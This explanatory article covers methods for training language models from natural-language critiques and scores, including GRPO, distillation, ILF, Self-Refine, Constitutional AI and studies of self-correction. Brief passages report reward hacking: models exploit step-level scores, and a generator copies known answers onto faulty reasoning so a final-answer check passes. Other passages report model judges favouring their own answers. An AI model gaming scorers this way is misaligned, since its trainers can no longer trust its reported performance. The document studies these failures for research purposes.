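# Training language models with written critiques and scores

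## How a language model learns from comments and scores

Training with written critiques and scores is a family of methods for improving a language model after its initial, general training on large amounts of text. The model being trained, here called the generator (papers often say policy, actor or student), answers a task. A critic reads the answer and returns a critique, which is a comment on that answer in ordinary language, and a numerical score. The score is very often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The critic may be a person, a program such as a test suite, another model, or the generator itself.

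Most reinforcement learning for mathematics and programming uses only the score, partly because a score, unlike a written critique, can go directly into the formula that updates the model. Training on critiques requires a way to turn them into changes to the model, and much of the difference between methods is in how they do this.

### Tokens, weights and fine-tuning

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the tokens so far, picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small changes to each one compound. For example, ten tokens at 0.9 each give the full sequence a probability of about 0.35. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are the many adjustable numbers inside it. Training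 changes the weights to make some continuations more likely and others less likely.

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Somebody supplies a question with a good answer, and training raises the probability of each token of that answer, given the question and the tokens before it. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, that the calculation is the same as in the model's first training, except that the trainer masks out the question so that the model learns to write answers rather than predict what users ask. Before fine-tuning, a model may continue "What is the capital of France?" with similar questions about Germany and Italy, but afterward it answers "Paris".

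Supervised fine-tuning needs a complete good answer to every question for the model to imitate, and it has no direct way to mark an answer as bad. A critique can still contribute indirectly if it helps the generator write a better second answer, which can then serve as the example.

### Reinforcement learning from a score

In reinforcement learning, the generator writes its own answers instead of imitating examples, a scorer rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer may compare the final result of a mathematics problem with a known one, or run tests on a program. In reward-only training, the generator learns from scores and never from critiques.

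Training decides how far to move the weights using an answer's advantage, which measures how much better the answer did than some baseline. The score alone is not enough, because a correct answer to an easy question is to be expected. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero changes nothing.

The common way of computing it is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization, needed an extra network to estimate the baseline. Confusingly, reinforcement learning papers call that network a "critic" too, though it writes no comments and only puts out a number. GRPO drops it. The generator answers the same question several times, and the mean score of the group is the baseline:

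advantage of an answer = its score − mean score of the group

Suppose the generator answers a question eight times and gets it right twice. The mean score is 2/8, or 0.25. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and each wrong one has 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The advantages always sum to zero (here, 2 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 = 0), so the update depends only on how the answers in the group compare with each other.

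| Correct answers out of 8 | Group mean | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none to discourage |

The original form of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. With two correct answers out of eight, the standard deviation is about 0.43, and the advantages become roughly +1.73 and −0.58. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed leaving out the division on the ground that it biases training, and many later methods use the plain difference. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with right-or-wrong scores, the strength of the update is proportional to the standard deviation with the division and to its square without it.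 By that formula, other things equal, a question with one correct answer in eight updates the weights 66 per cent as strongly as an evenly split one under the original rule, but only 44 per cent as strongly under the simpler rule. Lambert considers this a drawback of the simpler rule, since a question that the generator solves once in eight tries may be the one worth learning from.

On the top row of the table, the two rules give the same result. When all eight answers are wrong, which we call an all-wrong group, the mean and every advantage are zero, so the weights do not change. A group of eight correct answers also leaves the weights unchanged, but there the generator has little left to improve. All-wrong groups are common on problems where the generator is weak. If it solves a problem 5 per cent of the time, the chance that eight independent attempts all fail is 0.95⁸, or about 66 per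 cent. At a 1 per cent success rate, the chance is 92 per cent, and even 64 attempts would all fail about half the time. Some trainers discard these groups and sample other questions instead, as in the variant called DAPO. This avoids wasted updates, but the generator still learns nothing about the problem it could not solve.

The advantage is also the same for every token of an answer. When a long program fails because of one bad line, training makes the good lines less likely too. The method still works because the good lines also appear in successful programs, so the errors partly average out, but this takes many attempts.

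### What a score leaves out

Take a short program meant to compute an average:

```
def mean(xs):
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)
```

Suppose that the specification asks for 0 when the list is empty, and that one of the tests tries an empty list. The program crashes, and the test environment returns this:

```
ZeroDivisionError: division by zero
Line 2 in mean
Last executed input: []
```

The program scores 0, as it would if it computed a median, contained a typing error or were blank. The error message rules out nearly all of these possibilities. It gives the kind of failure, the line and the input that caused it, so anyone who can program can see that the code doesn't handle an empty list. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) uses feedback of this form, modelled on the programming-exercise site LeetCode. It describes the score as an information bottleneck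 because the score shows whether an attempt failed but not what went wrong.

Even the message is incomplete, because it doesn't specify what the function should return for an empty list. A critic who knows the specification could add "return 0 when the list is empty", and the fix would then only require writing the code.

A right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit of information, however long the answer is. It carries less when the outcome is predictable. If attempts fail 95 per cent of the time, for example, a score carries about 0.29 bits on average. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes written feedback as a middle ground that is richer than a score and takes less work to produce than a full worked solution.

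Evaluators often have more detailed feedback than a score, but the training procedure discards it. The Stanford AI Lab blog post *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* gives the example of a cake judge who admires the ganache and wants many more cherries, but writes down only "4/5". The baker learns that this cake did better than one rated 3, but not that it needed more cherries. The same happens when the judge is a model. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) points out that model judges commonly write out their reasoning before they give a number, and that training then keeps only the number.

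Giving each step of the answer its own score helps locate a fault. A low score on line 2 would direct attention to the division, but it would not identify the empty list as the problem. According to Stanford AI Lab, step-by-step scores are also hard to design and easy for a model to exploit by raising its score without doing the task any better.

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) offers a theoretical version of the argument. It defines a quantity, the transfer eluder dimension, for how well feedback reduces uncertainty about the score an untried answer would get. When this quantity is small, one comment removes much of the uncertainty, and learning from comments can be more efficient than learning from scores. *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a problem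 whose solution is a fixed series of steps. If there are ten steps with five options each, a learner told only that its complete attempts are wrong may have to search through nearly ten million combinations (5 to the tenth power). If each critique identifies the first wrong step, the learner can work out the steps one at a time, in about 50 tries. If the critique also gives the right option, about ten tries are enough.

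These counts overstate the benefit of critiques because they assume that critiques are always correct and that the learner starts by guessing blindly, which no trained generator does. A critique that reads only "this solution is incorrect" leaves the worst case at ten million, just as the score does. A critique is more useful than a score only when it adds information, such as where the error is or how to fix it.

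### Distillation

Distillation is a third way to change the weights, and it provides far more than one bit of information per answer. A student model learns to match a teacher model's next-token probabilities. In its full form, distillation gives the student the teacher's probability for every possible token at each position, including plausible alternatives, whereas supervised fine-tuning presents only one token as the right continuation.

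The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p(i) log(p(i)/q(i)), where i runs over the possible next tokens. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. If the student gives two tokens equal probability and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1, KL(student‖teacher) is about 0.51 and KL(teacher‖student) is about 0.37, using natural logarithms. The order therefore matters, and methods differ in which distribution they put first.

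It also matters whether the student or the teacher writes the text on which the two are compared. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines, uses chess to explain why. Learning from the teacher's texts is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions in which a beginner gets stuck. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and being told only who won. On-policy distillation is like playing your own games while a teacher grades every move.

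All this requires a better teacher, which developers working on the most capable models may not have. Self-distillation avoids this problem by using the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees extra information, such as the error message above, while the student sees only the task. Given the message, the model should assign a lower probability to the function starting with the division and a higher probability to it starting with a check for an empty list. Training then moves the probabilities the model assigns without the message towards those it assigns with it. Some methods use the difference between the two to calculate a separate advantage for each token.

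The signal is dense, but it can still be wrong. Thinking Machines mentions that a student imitating a teacher's texts can pick up the style and confidence without the factual accuracy. In self-distillation, the teacher has only the generator's knowledge and the comment to draw on, so a misleading comment makes the teacher misleading too.

### The general loop

Most methods that combine critiques with scores are versions of one loop.

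1. The generator receives a task and writes one or more answers.
2. The critic reads each answer and returns a critique and a score. For the averaging program, these would be the error message and a 0.
3. The generator receives the task again, this time with its first answer and the critique, and writes a refinement. Here that might be the same function with an added line that returns 0 for an empty list.
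4. The critic, or a separate check, scores the refinement, and the trainer selects what to learn from. One common rule keeps a refinement only if it is better than the first answer.
5. The trainer updates the weights, by supervised fine-tuning on the selected answers, by reinforcement learning with their advantages, or by distillation, and the loop starts again with the changed generator.

Not every method runs all five steps. Self-distillation can skip the third, because it only recomputes the probabilities of the first answer given the comment. Other methods run the refinement step only where it is most useful, for example by adding refined answers to a group of answers that are all wrong, so that the group has better and worse answers to compare.

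In the fifth step, the designer chooses which prompt to pair with the refinement, and this choice changes what the generator learns. The generator wrote the refinement in response to a long prompt containing the task, a failed attempt and a critique. Training it to produce the refinement from that long prompt makes it better at using critiques, while training it to produce the refinement from the task alone makes it better at first attempts. Song and colleagues want better first attempts, because people who use a model generally expect a good answer straight away and have no critic to hand. A few kinds of critic remain available after training, such as the tests a programming assistant can run while it works, but a human expert's comments usually stop when training does. The designer therefore needs to know whether the critic will be available when the model is used.

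Choosing a critic mostly means trading off reliability, the range of tasks it can judge, and price. A test suite is reliable for what it tests but can't judge an essay. A person can comment on nearly anything but is slow and expensive. Lambert puts the 2026 price of a single human preference judgment, which takes less work than a written critique, at a dollar or more, and the price of a model's judgment at under a cent. The generator can also critique its own output, which takes almost no setup. But self-critique adds no new facts about the task unless there is an outside check, meaning information about correctness that the generator did not produce, such as a known answer, test results, or feedback from a person or another model.

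The information given to the critic limits what its critique can contain. Zhang and colleagues compare three kinds of critique. The simplest is a sentence stating that the solution is incorrect, the second adds the known answer, such as 7/25, and the most detailed examines the solution step by step and ends in a verdict. Adding content does not always make a critique better, because a generator given the answer can copy it to the end of a refinement whose reasoning is as bad as before, and a scorer that compares final answers will mark it correct.

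Methods also use the score in different ways. Some, such as GRPO, use it to set the direction and strength of the update. Others use it only to decide which refinements to keep, or to reward the critic for advice that led to a better answer. A few methods are designed to work without a score.

### Why keep a score at all

Comments are much richer than scores, but training still needs the score because a comment can be wrong. Suppose the critic of the averaging program had written "use whole-number division". A cooperative generator would replace `/` with `//`. The new program would still crash on an empty list, and it would now give 1 as the average of 1 and 2. The exchange alone would look successful, since the critic gave specific advice and the generator followed it, but the tests would show that the program got worse. Without the tests, training would teach the generator to write the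 worse version on its first attempt.

Model critics especially need this protection. Lambert reports that language models are inconsistent judges and tend to prefer their own answers to those of other models. Averaging over many examples would not remove that preference, because it always favors the same side. Rewarding critics for correct verdicts only partly solves the problem. *EnGRICH* (2026), a paper on training model judges with human critiques, warns that rewarding a critic only for its final judgment may reinforce unreliable critiques that happen to reach the right one.

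How well a score protects against a bad comment depends on where the score comes from. Tests and known answers are independent of the comment, but they can also miss errors. For example, a function that always returns 0 passes a test suite that tries only the empty list. In the model-based version of the loop that Zhang and colleagues describe, the score is the verdict at the end of the critique. A critic that misreads the answer therefore gives both bad advice and a bad score, and the loop has no other check that would reveal the error.

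Even an independent score measures the quality of the answer, not the comment. The generator may ignore a bad comment and still produce a good answer, or receive an accurate one and fail to fix the problem, so a good result after a single comment is weak evidence that the comment was right. Over many attempts, however, better comments should lead to better refinements, so the scores of those refinements can be used to train the critic as well.

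## Human-written feedback turned into training examples: ILF

Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF) was the first full description of a simple method: a person comments on an answer, a model revises it, and the trainer fine-tunes on the best revision. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts. Its models date from the GPT-3 era, and later methods have replaced nearly every part of it, mostly in response to weaknesses visible in its own experiments.

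One round goes as follows.

1. FeedME, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, summarizes a post.
2. A person writes a comment on the summary's most important shortcoming.
3. FeedME receives the post, the summary and the comment, and writes five refinements.
4. A selector picks the refinement that best uses the comment.
5. The trainer fine-tunes GPT-3 to produce that refinement from the post alone.

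The last step leaves out the comment, so the finished model can be used without a critic. OpenAI's service did not allow customers to fine-tune FeedME, the model whose outputs people had commented on, so the researchers trained the original GPT-3 instead.

The third step needs a model that can act on a comment, and few could at the time. Scheurer and colleagues tested this by asking models to remove up to three named offensive words from a sentence and leave the rest unchanged. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, got the sentence exactly right 38.5 per cent of the time, and the next largest, with 6.7 billion, did so 8.2 per cent of the time.

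### The selector

A summary has no test suite, so the score had to come from somewhere else. ILF takes it from FeedME, which reads the first summary, the comment and a refinement, and answers yes or no to a question such as whether the new text incorporates the comment. The score uses the probabilities that the model gives to the two words:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.75. Because the score depends on the question's wording, the selector averages the probability of "Yes" over five wordings and picks the refinement with the highest average.

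To test this, human evaluators ranked refinements, and the researchers counted how often each selector's choice beat one picked at random. A selector no better than chance would win 50 per cent of the time. The standard errors are about 3 percentage points.

| Selector | Wins against a random pick |
|---|---|
| Similarity between refinement and comment | 48.3% |
| Yes/no question, single wordings | 50.0% to 58.0% |
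| Yes/no question, average of five wordings | 56.0% |
| Reward models trained on 5,000 human comparisons | 61.8% and 63.3% |
| Longest refinement | 65.0% |

The similarity selector came from *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022), a smaller forerunner of ILF. The selector converts the comment and each refinement into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the refinement closest to the comment. It worked there because the researchers wrote all 100 comments themselves and usually described what a better summary would contain. But a good refinement need not resemble a comment such as "this is too vague", and when 31 hired annotators wrote as they liked, the selector did no better than chance.

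The bottom row is more awkward for ILF, because taking the longest refinement beat the method's own selector. Length probably helped because 77 per cent of the comments were about important information missing from the summary, and a longer summary has room for more. Scheurer and colleagues treat length as a trick specific to this task and recommend the yes/no question as the general method. That is reasonable, since longer answers are not better for every task, but the selector's score was still weak in these experiments. The score also measures only whether the refinement followed the comment, so it does not guard against mistaken comments.

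A separate comparison shows how much each part contributed. When FeedME revised its summary without seeing a comment, evaluators preferred the new version 59.4 per cent of the time. This rose to 63.9 per cent with the comment and 69.1 per cent when the selector was added, so about half of the improvement came from having a second try. The comment helped more with the particular fault it named, which refinements fixed 30.8 per cent of the time without the comment, 49.6 per cent with it and 57.4 per cent after selection.

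### ILF as Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference is the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, and Scheurer and colleagues derive ILF as an approximation to it. The starting point, or prior, is the probability that the model currently gives to each possible summary of a post. The evidence is that the summary is good by human standards. Bayes' rule then gives

new probability ∝ old probability × chance that the summary is good

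where ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose there are only three possible summaries, with prior probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and that their chances of being good are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The products are 0.07, 0.10 and 0.09, which rescale to about 0.27, 0.38 and 0.35. The best summary has gone from 10 per cent to 35 per cent.

No trainer can do this sum for real, because there are too many possible summaries and nobody knows how good each one is. ILF replaces it with sampling, in three steps:

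1. The comment steers the model towards good summaries that it would rarely write unprompted, so that even five refinements should include some strong candidates.
2. The selector's score stands in for the chance of being good. Each candidate gets a weight proportional to exp(score/β), where a smaller β favors the top scorer more sharply. With scores of 0.9 and 0.8, the better refinement gets 2.7 times the weight at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 times at β = 0.01. ILF takes β all the way towards zero, which amounts to keeping the best refinement and dropping the rest.
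3. Fine-tuning on the survivor moves the model's probabilities towards the revised ones. The trained model can then serve as the prior for another round.

The derivation links ILF to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training on human preferences. RLHF first trains a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then trains the generator to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, and in that form it can, like ILF, be interpreted as Bayesian inference.

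By this argument, ILF should work if the comments are informative and the selector gives better texts higher scores. The argument can't show that these conditions hold, and the selector tests give only modest support for the second.

### Results on summaries

The training set had 5,000 posts. For each post, an annotator chose between two summaries, commented on a third, and wrote an ideal summary of up to 48 tokens. This let the researchers compare three kinds of human data on the same posts. Collecting the data and running the human evaluations cost $40,000.

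Evaluators then ranked the models' summaries of 698 new posts against summaries written by annotators. A win rate of 50 per cent means evaluators preferred the model's summaries as often as the human ones. The two rounds of evaluation used partly different methods.

| Method | First evaluation | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| FeedME without further training | 22.5% | not included |
| Fine-tuning on FeedME's first summaries | 27.3% | not included |
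| Fine-tuning on human summaries | 28.9% | 35.4% |
| Fine-tuning on refinements (ILF) | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Fine-tuning on comments and refinements together | not included | 26.1% |
| Comparisons only: best of 64 FeedME summaries | above 31.3% | 45.1% |
| ILF and comparisons: best of 64 ILF summaries | not included | 50.8% |

Scheurer and colleagues conclude that ILF outperforms fine-tuning on human summaries. But its lead is only 2.4 points in the first evaluation and 0.6 in the second, with standard errors of nearly 2 points on each figure, so it is safer to say that the two methods perform about equally well. Even that is surprising, because evaluators clearly preferred the human summaries to the refinements when comparing them directly. With only 100 comments, ILF won 19.6 per cent of the time, which is worse than FeedME with no extra training. The earlier 2022 paper reported a 51 per cent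 win rate from 100 comments, but against summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Evaluators preferred the annotators' summaries to the Reddit users' summaries 72 per cent of the time.

The clearest result is that comments and comparisons work better together. In the last two rows, a reward model trained on the comparisons picks the best of 64 summaries. The chosen summaries won 45.1 per cent of the time when FeedME wrote them and 50.8 per cent when the ILF model did. The comments improve the generator during training, and the comparisons filter its output afterward. This filtering takes much more computation per summary. It also makes the 45.1 per cent for comparisons hard to compare with the 36.0 per cent for ILF alone, which was measured on single summaries without filtering. The evaluation did not include a model fine-tuned on human summaries with the same choice of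 64, so some of the final gain might not depend on the comments.

### The version for code

For programs, unit tests are a much better way to select refinements than the yes/no question. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024), the published paper that brings the summarization and programming work together, uses them. In its example, a function should add up every other element of a list but adds up all of them. The comment points this out and advises taking the list in steps of two. The refinement changes `sum(lst)` to `sum(lst[::2])`, passes the tests and becomes a training example.

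The generator was CodeGen-Mono, a model with 6.1 billion weights, and the tasks came from a set of 974 beginners' Python problems. The researchers sampled 30 programs per task and collected comments only where all 30 failed. A model this small was poor at using comments. Given one worked example, it repaired a program within ten tries on 13.8 per cent of tasks, though this fell to 4.0 per cent when the researchers gave it comments written for other programs. They therefore trained a second copy of the model to repair programs, using 44 comments paired with human-written repairs. This refiner produced at least one passing program for 78 of 128 further tasks. The researchers then trained the generator only on these repairs, using one program per task.

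On 100 test tasks, the trained generator solved 36 per cent at the first attempt, up from 26 per cent before training. Fine-tuning on human-written repairs of the same tasks gave 33 per cent, and fine-tuning on the reference solutions supplied with the problems gave 22 per cent, worse than no training. The paper's abstract reports a gain from 22 to 36 per cent because it compares against the model fine-tuned on reference solutions, but the gain over the untrained model is 10 points.

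Chen and colleagues count 122 human comments used to get this result, 44 for the refiner and 78 for the generator. They leave out the comments people wrote on the 50 tasks where no refinement passed, which bring the total to 172.

The model learned more from its own repaired programs than from correct reference solutions. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because the repairs are closer to what the model already writes, so learning them takes a smaller adjustment. The reference set did contain more programs to which the model assigned very low probability. The summarization results complicate this explanation. GPT-3 also assigned higher probability to refinements than to human summaries, but fine-tuning on refinements moved it further from its starting point, with a KL divergence of 1.10 against 0.55 for human summaries, the opposite of what Scheurer and colleagues had expected.

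### Limits, and what later methods changed

Comments are slow and expensive to collect. On the summarization task, an annotator took about 62 seconds to compare two summaries, 183 to write a comment and 196 to write an ideal summary, so commenting saved only 13 seconds over writing the summary. In the code study, a comment with its repair took 27 minutes on average and cost $23. Comments are also hard to reuse. In *Imitation learning from Language Feedback*, a LessWrong post, the method's developers explain that a reward model, once trained, can keep scoring new answers, whereas ILF needs a new comment for every answer it refines.

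Model-written comments were not yet good enough to replace human ones. When an InstructGPT model wrote both the comments and the refinements, the trained generator scored 19 or 25 per cent, depending on the prompt, compared with 26 per cent before training. In the preprint of the code study, *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (2023), Chen, Scheurer and colleagues examined 50 human comments and 50 from InstructGPT. InstructGPT found nothing to correct in 14 per cent of its comments, although every program had failed its tests. They predicted that the gap would narrow as models improved, and later methods mostly use models or programs as critics. For example, in *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models* (2024), Zhong, Misra and colleagues had a large model judge which of an agent's actions were productive, trained a small model to make the same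 judgments, and then trained the agent to imitate the approved actions. CTRL and Critique-RL train the critic, rewarding it when its advice leads to a better answer, and DeepSeekMath-V2 adds a check on the comments.

ILF's examples are also fixed before training starts. In the main experiments, all the comments concern outputs from before training, so they don't cover any new mistakes the trained model makes. ILF allows for further rounds, but the evidence for them is mixed. Scheurer and colleagues tried up to three rounds of 100 comments each. Training round after round did no better than training once on the same number of first-round refinements, with win rates of 49.4 per cent after two rounds and 50.9 per cent after three. Training the original model on all three rounds together won 55.6 per cent of the time, which suggests that the later comments were useful but that the model lost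 some of its earlier learning when trained in stages. Critique-GRPO instead has the generator write refinements throughout training, so the examples change as the generator does.

Finally, ILF learns nothing from refinements that fail. In the code study, the trainer discarded the 81 per cent of the refiner's attempts that failed the tests. This removed all 50 tasks without a passing refinement, which were probably the hardest, since the refiner did worse when a comment listed several bugs. Keeping only the successes is called rejection sampling, and Song and colleagues later found it weaker than methods with a baseline. Their method, RLTF, compares refinements with a baseline, so the model can also learn from bad ones. SDPO doesn't need a successful refinement, because it uses the comment to re-evaluate each token of the failed answer. Feedback-conditional policies skip the selection step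 and train on good and bad answers alike, each paired with its comment.

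## A model criticising itself with no outside check

Human comments are expensive, and the cheapest replacement is to have the model that wrote the answers comment on them itself. The ILF experiments gave some evidence that this could work, since FeedME's summaries improved somewhat even when it revised them without a comment. The difficulty is that the model has to notice its own mistakes.

Self-critique is much easier when something outside the model helps it notice errors. For example, a model might read a failed test report before commenting on its program. Without an outside check, the model has to reread the program and decide for itself whether anything is wrong. Papers have used "self-correction" for both cases.

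### The case for self-critique

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known version of this idea. It uses one model with three prompts and involves no training.

1. The first prompt asks for an answer.
2. The second shows the model its answer and asks for feedback. Examples in the prompt steer it towards comments that point to a particular phrase or line and propose a concrete change.
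3. The third shows the model the task, its earlier answers and the feedback, and asks for a better version.

The second and third steps repeat up to four times. In one example, the model writes a loop that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n. In its feedback, it describes the loop as slow and suggests the formula n(n+1)/2, which it then uses in the refinement.

Across seven tasks and three models, scores rose by about 20 points on average. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

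| Task | First answer | After self-critique |
|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a text | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Writing a sentence with 20 to 30 given concepts | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making programs faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| School mathematics | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The two numbers in the first row add up to 100 because they are shares of a head-to-head comparison. A tie would be 50 each, so the 49-point "gain" is a margin of victory, though still a large one.

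The content of the feedback mattered too. On the sentiment task, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 when it revised without feedback. When people compared a refined answer with four written independently, they preferred the refined one to all four, which suggests that the method did more than give the model extra tries.

Mathematics was the exception. ChatGPT's feedback on 94 per cent of its solutions was that everything looked good. When an outside source identified the wrong answers for the model, the gain rose to more than 5 points.

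### Training on self-criticized answers

Self-Refine does not change the model's weights, so the model must repeat the loop for every question. The AI company Anthropic had already used self-critique to produce training data in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The researchers started with a model that had been trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm, and gave it 182,831 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. In their example, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. When told to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, the model replies that breaking in would invade the neighbour's privacy. It then rewrites the answer to advise against doing so.

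The instructions came from a list of 16 principles, called the "constitution". The model revised each answer four times, using a randomly drawn principle each time. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model to produce the revisions from the user's prompt alone, without the critiques, as in ILF. They mixed in ordinary answers to other prompts to keep the model helpful. Unlike ILF, this stage had no selector, and revisions from all four rounds went into the training set.

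Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful but also less helpful than the helpful-only model. It was more harmful than a model trained on human judgments of both helpfulness and harmlessness. In a second stage, the model used the principles to choose the better answer in each pair. A preference model was trained on these choices, and reinforcement learning then used its scores. This produced a less harmful model than human feedback had, without human labels for harm. People still supplied the principles and the labels for helpfulness.

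Bai and colleagues also tried skipping the critique and asking for a revision directly. A preference model trained on human comparisons scored revisions that followed a critique higher than direct revisions when the generator was small, but hardly any differently when it was large. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were still generally less harmful than its original responses. For large models, most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from giving the model a written principle and a second try. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques partly because they make the model's reasons easier to inspect.

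Self-critique can help when a model is better at recognizing a good answer than at writing one on the first try. This is plausible for tone and harm, because an insult or a dangerous instruction is visible in the text, the prompt can describe what to look for, and many different rewrites would be acceptable. A wrong solution to a mathematics problem, however, can look correct. Checking it takes much the same skill as solving the problem, and a model that misread the question once may well misread it again.

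### The 2023 tests on reasoning

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked a model to answer a question. They then had it review its answer for problems and answer again using the review, for up to two rounds. The model received no information about whether its answers were right, a setting they called intrinsic self-correction. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions.

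| Model and test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, mathematics | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama 2, mathematics | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

No model improved by reviewing its own answers. Some of the losses are small, because every model except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions per test, so 4 points is eight questions. But the changes all go in the same direction, and rewording the review prompt didn't reverse them. On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 usually kept its answer, and when it didn't, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a wrong one.

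Earlier papers had reported large gains on the same tests, which Huang and colleagues traced to the use of known answers to decide when to stop. If the loop ends as soon as the answer is right, the model can't replace a right answer with a wrong one, so extra rounds can only help. With this rule, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8 to 89.7 per cent on the common-sense questions instead of falling to 41.8. Random guessing could produce most of this gain without any self-criticism. Each question has five options, so a program that made two different guesses among the remaining four would fix half of the wrong answers and reach about 88 per cent.

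Cost also matters, because one round of self-correction takes three calls to the model, and the same money could buy three independent answers and a majority vote. Huang and colleagues compared voting with a related method called multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model read and criticize each other's answers. On the mathematics problems, a single answer was right 76.7 per cent of the time. Debate reached 83.2 per cent with six responses and 83.0 with nine, while voting with the same numbers of responses reached 85.3 and 88.2. They did not compare voting with a single model reviewing itself, but self-review is unlikely to have won, because it scored below the model's own first answer.

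Huang and colleagues also re-examined one of Self-Refine's successes, a task in which the model must use all the given concepts. The original first prompt did not clearly ask for all of them, and only the feedback step did. In Self-Refine's own results, ChatGPT's coverage of the concepts rose from 44.0 to 67.0 per cent. When they put the requirement into the first prompt, a slightly different version of ChatGPT covered 81.8 per cent at the first attempt, and self-correction then lowered this to 75.1 per cent.

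### Conditions for a fair test

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed the field up to May 2024 and found these problems in many papers. A fair test of whether a model can correct itself unaided has to meet two conditions:

- Known answers play no part in the loop, not even in deciding when to stop.
- The model writes its first answer with the best available prompt and with all the information it will have when correcting it.

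A paper that claims self-correction is better than other methods must compare it with a strong alternative that uses similar compute, such as a majority vote over several answers. Kamoi and colleagues also recommend measuring the critiques themselves, for example by how often they detect an error, because the final answer can improve for other reasons.

By these standards, the survey found no convincing case of a model correcting itself through prompting alone on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks where checking is unusually easy. For example, a model asked to name politicians born in New York can check each name separately, and a model asked to make 24 from four given numbers can redo the arithmetic. The survey also concluded that self-correction works when the model gets reliable outside feedback or has been fine-tuned on enough data.

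Self-Refine and Constitutional AI fail the second condition. Some of Self-Refine's first prompts contained examples with wrong labels, and nobody had told Anthropic's starting model to avoid harm. I think the objection is much stronger against Self-Refine, which claims to improve a model's best answers, than against Constitutional AI, which needed good revisions to train on. Bad first drafts don't make those revisions worse. Still, asking for harmless answers from the start might have produced equally good training data.

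### Finding errors and fixing them

A failed self-correction could mean the model missed the error or couldn't repair it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues tested these two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023). They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 model to simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically and tracking objects as people swap them. They then labelled the first wrong step in each solution. The human annotators had no special expertise and agreed almost perfectly.

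Models did far worse. The best of the five, GPT-4, correctly located the mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, 52.9 per cent of the time. GPT-4 had not written these solutions, so bias towards its own work can't explain the result.

To test whether PaLM 2 could correct a mistake once it was located, Tyen and colleagues told it where the first one was, without explaining the error. The model rewrote that step until it got something different, then continued from there. This fixed between 18 and 44 per cent of the wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5 to 22 per cent when the location was random. It also spoiled up to 11 per cent of the answers that had been right despite a faulty step. For most tasks, they estimated that the method would fix more answers than it spoiled once a critic located 60 to 70 per cent of mistakes correctly, a level GPT-4 did not reach.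 A model that is nearly always right would need an even better critic, because more of its answers could be spoiled.

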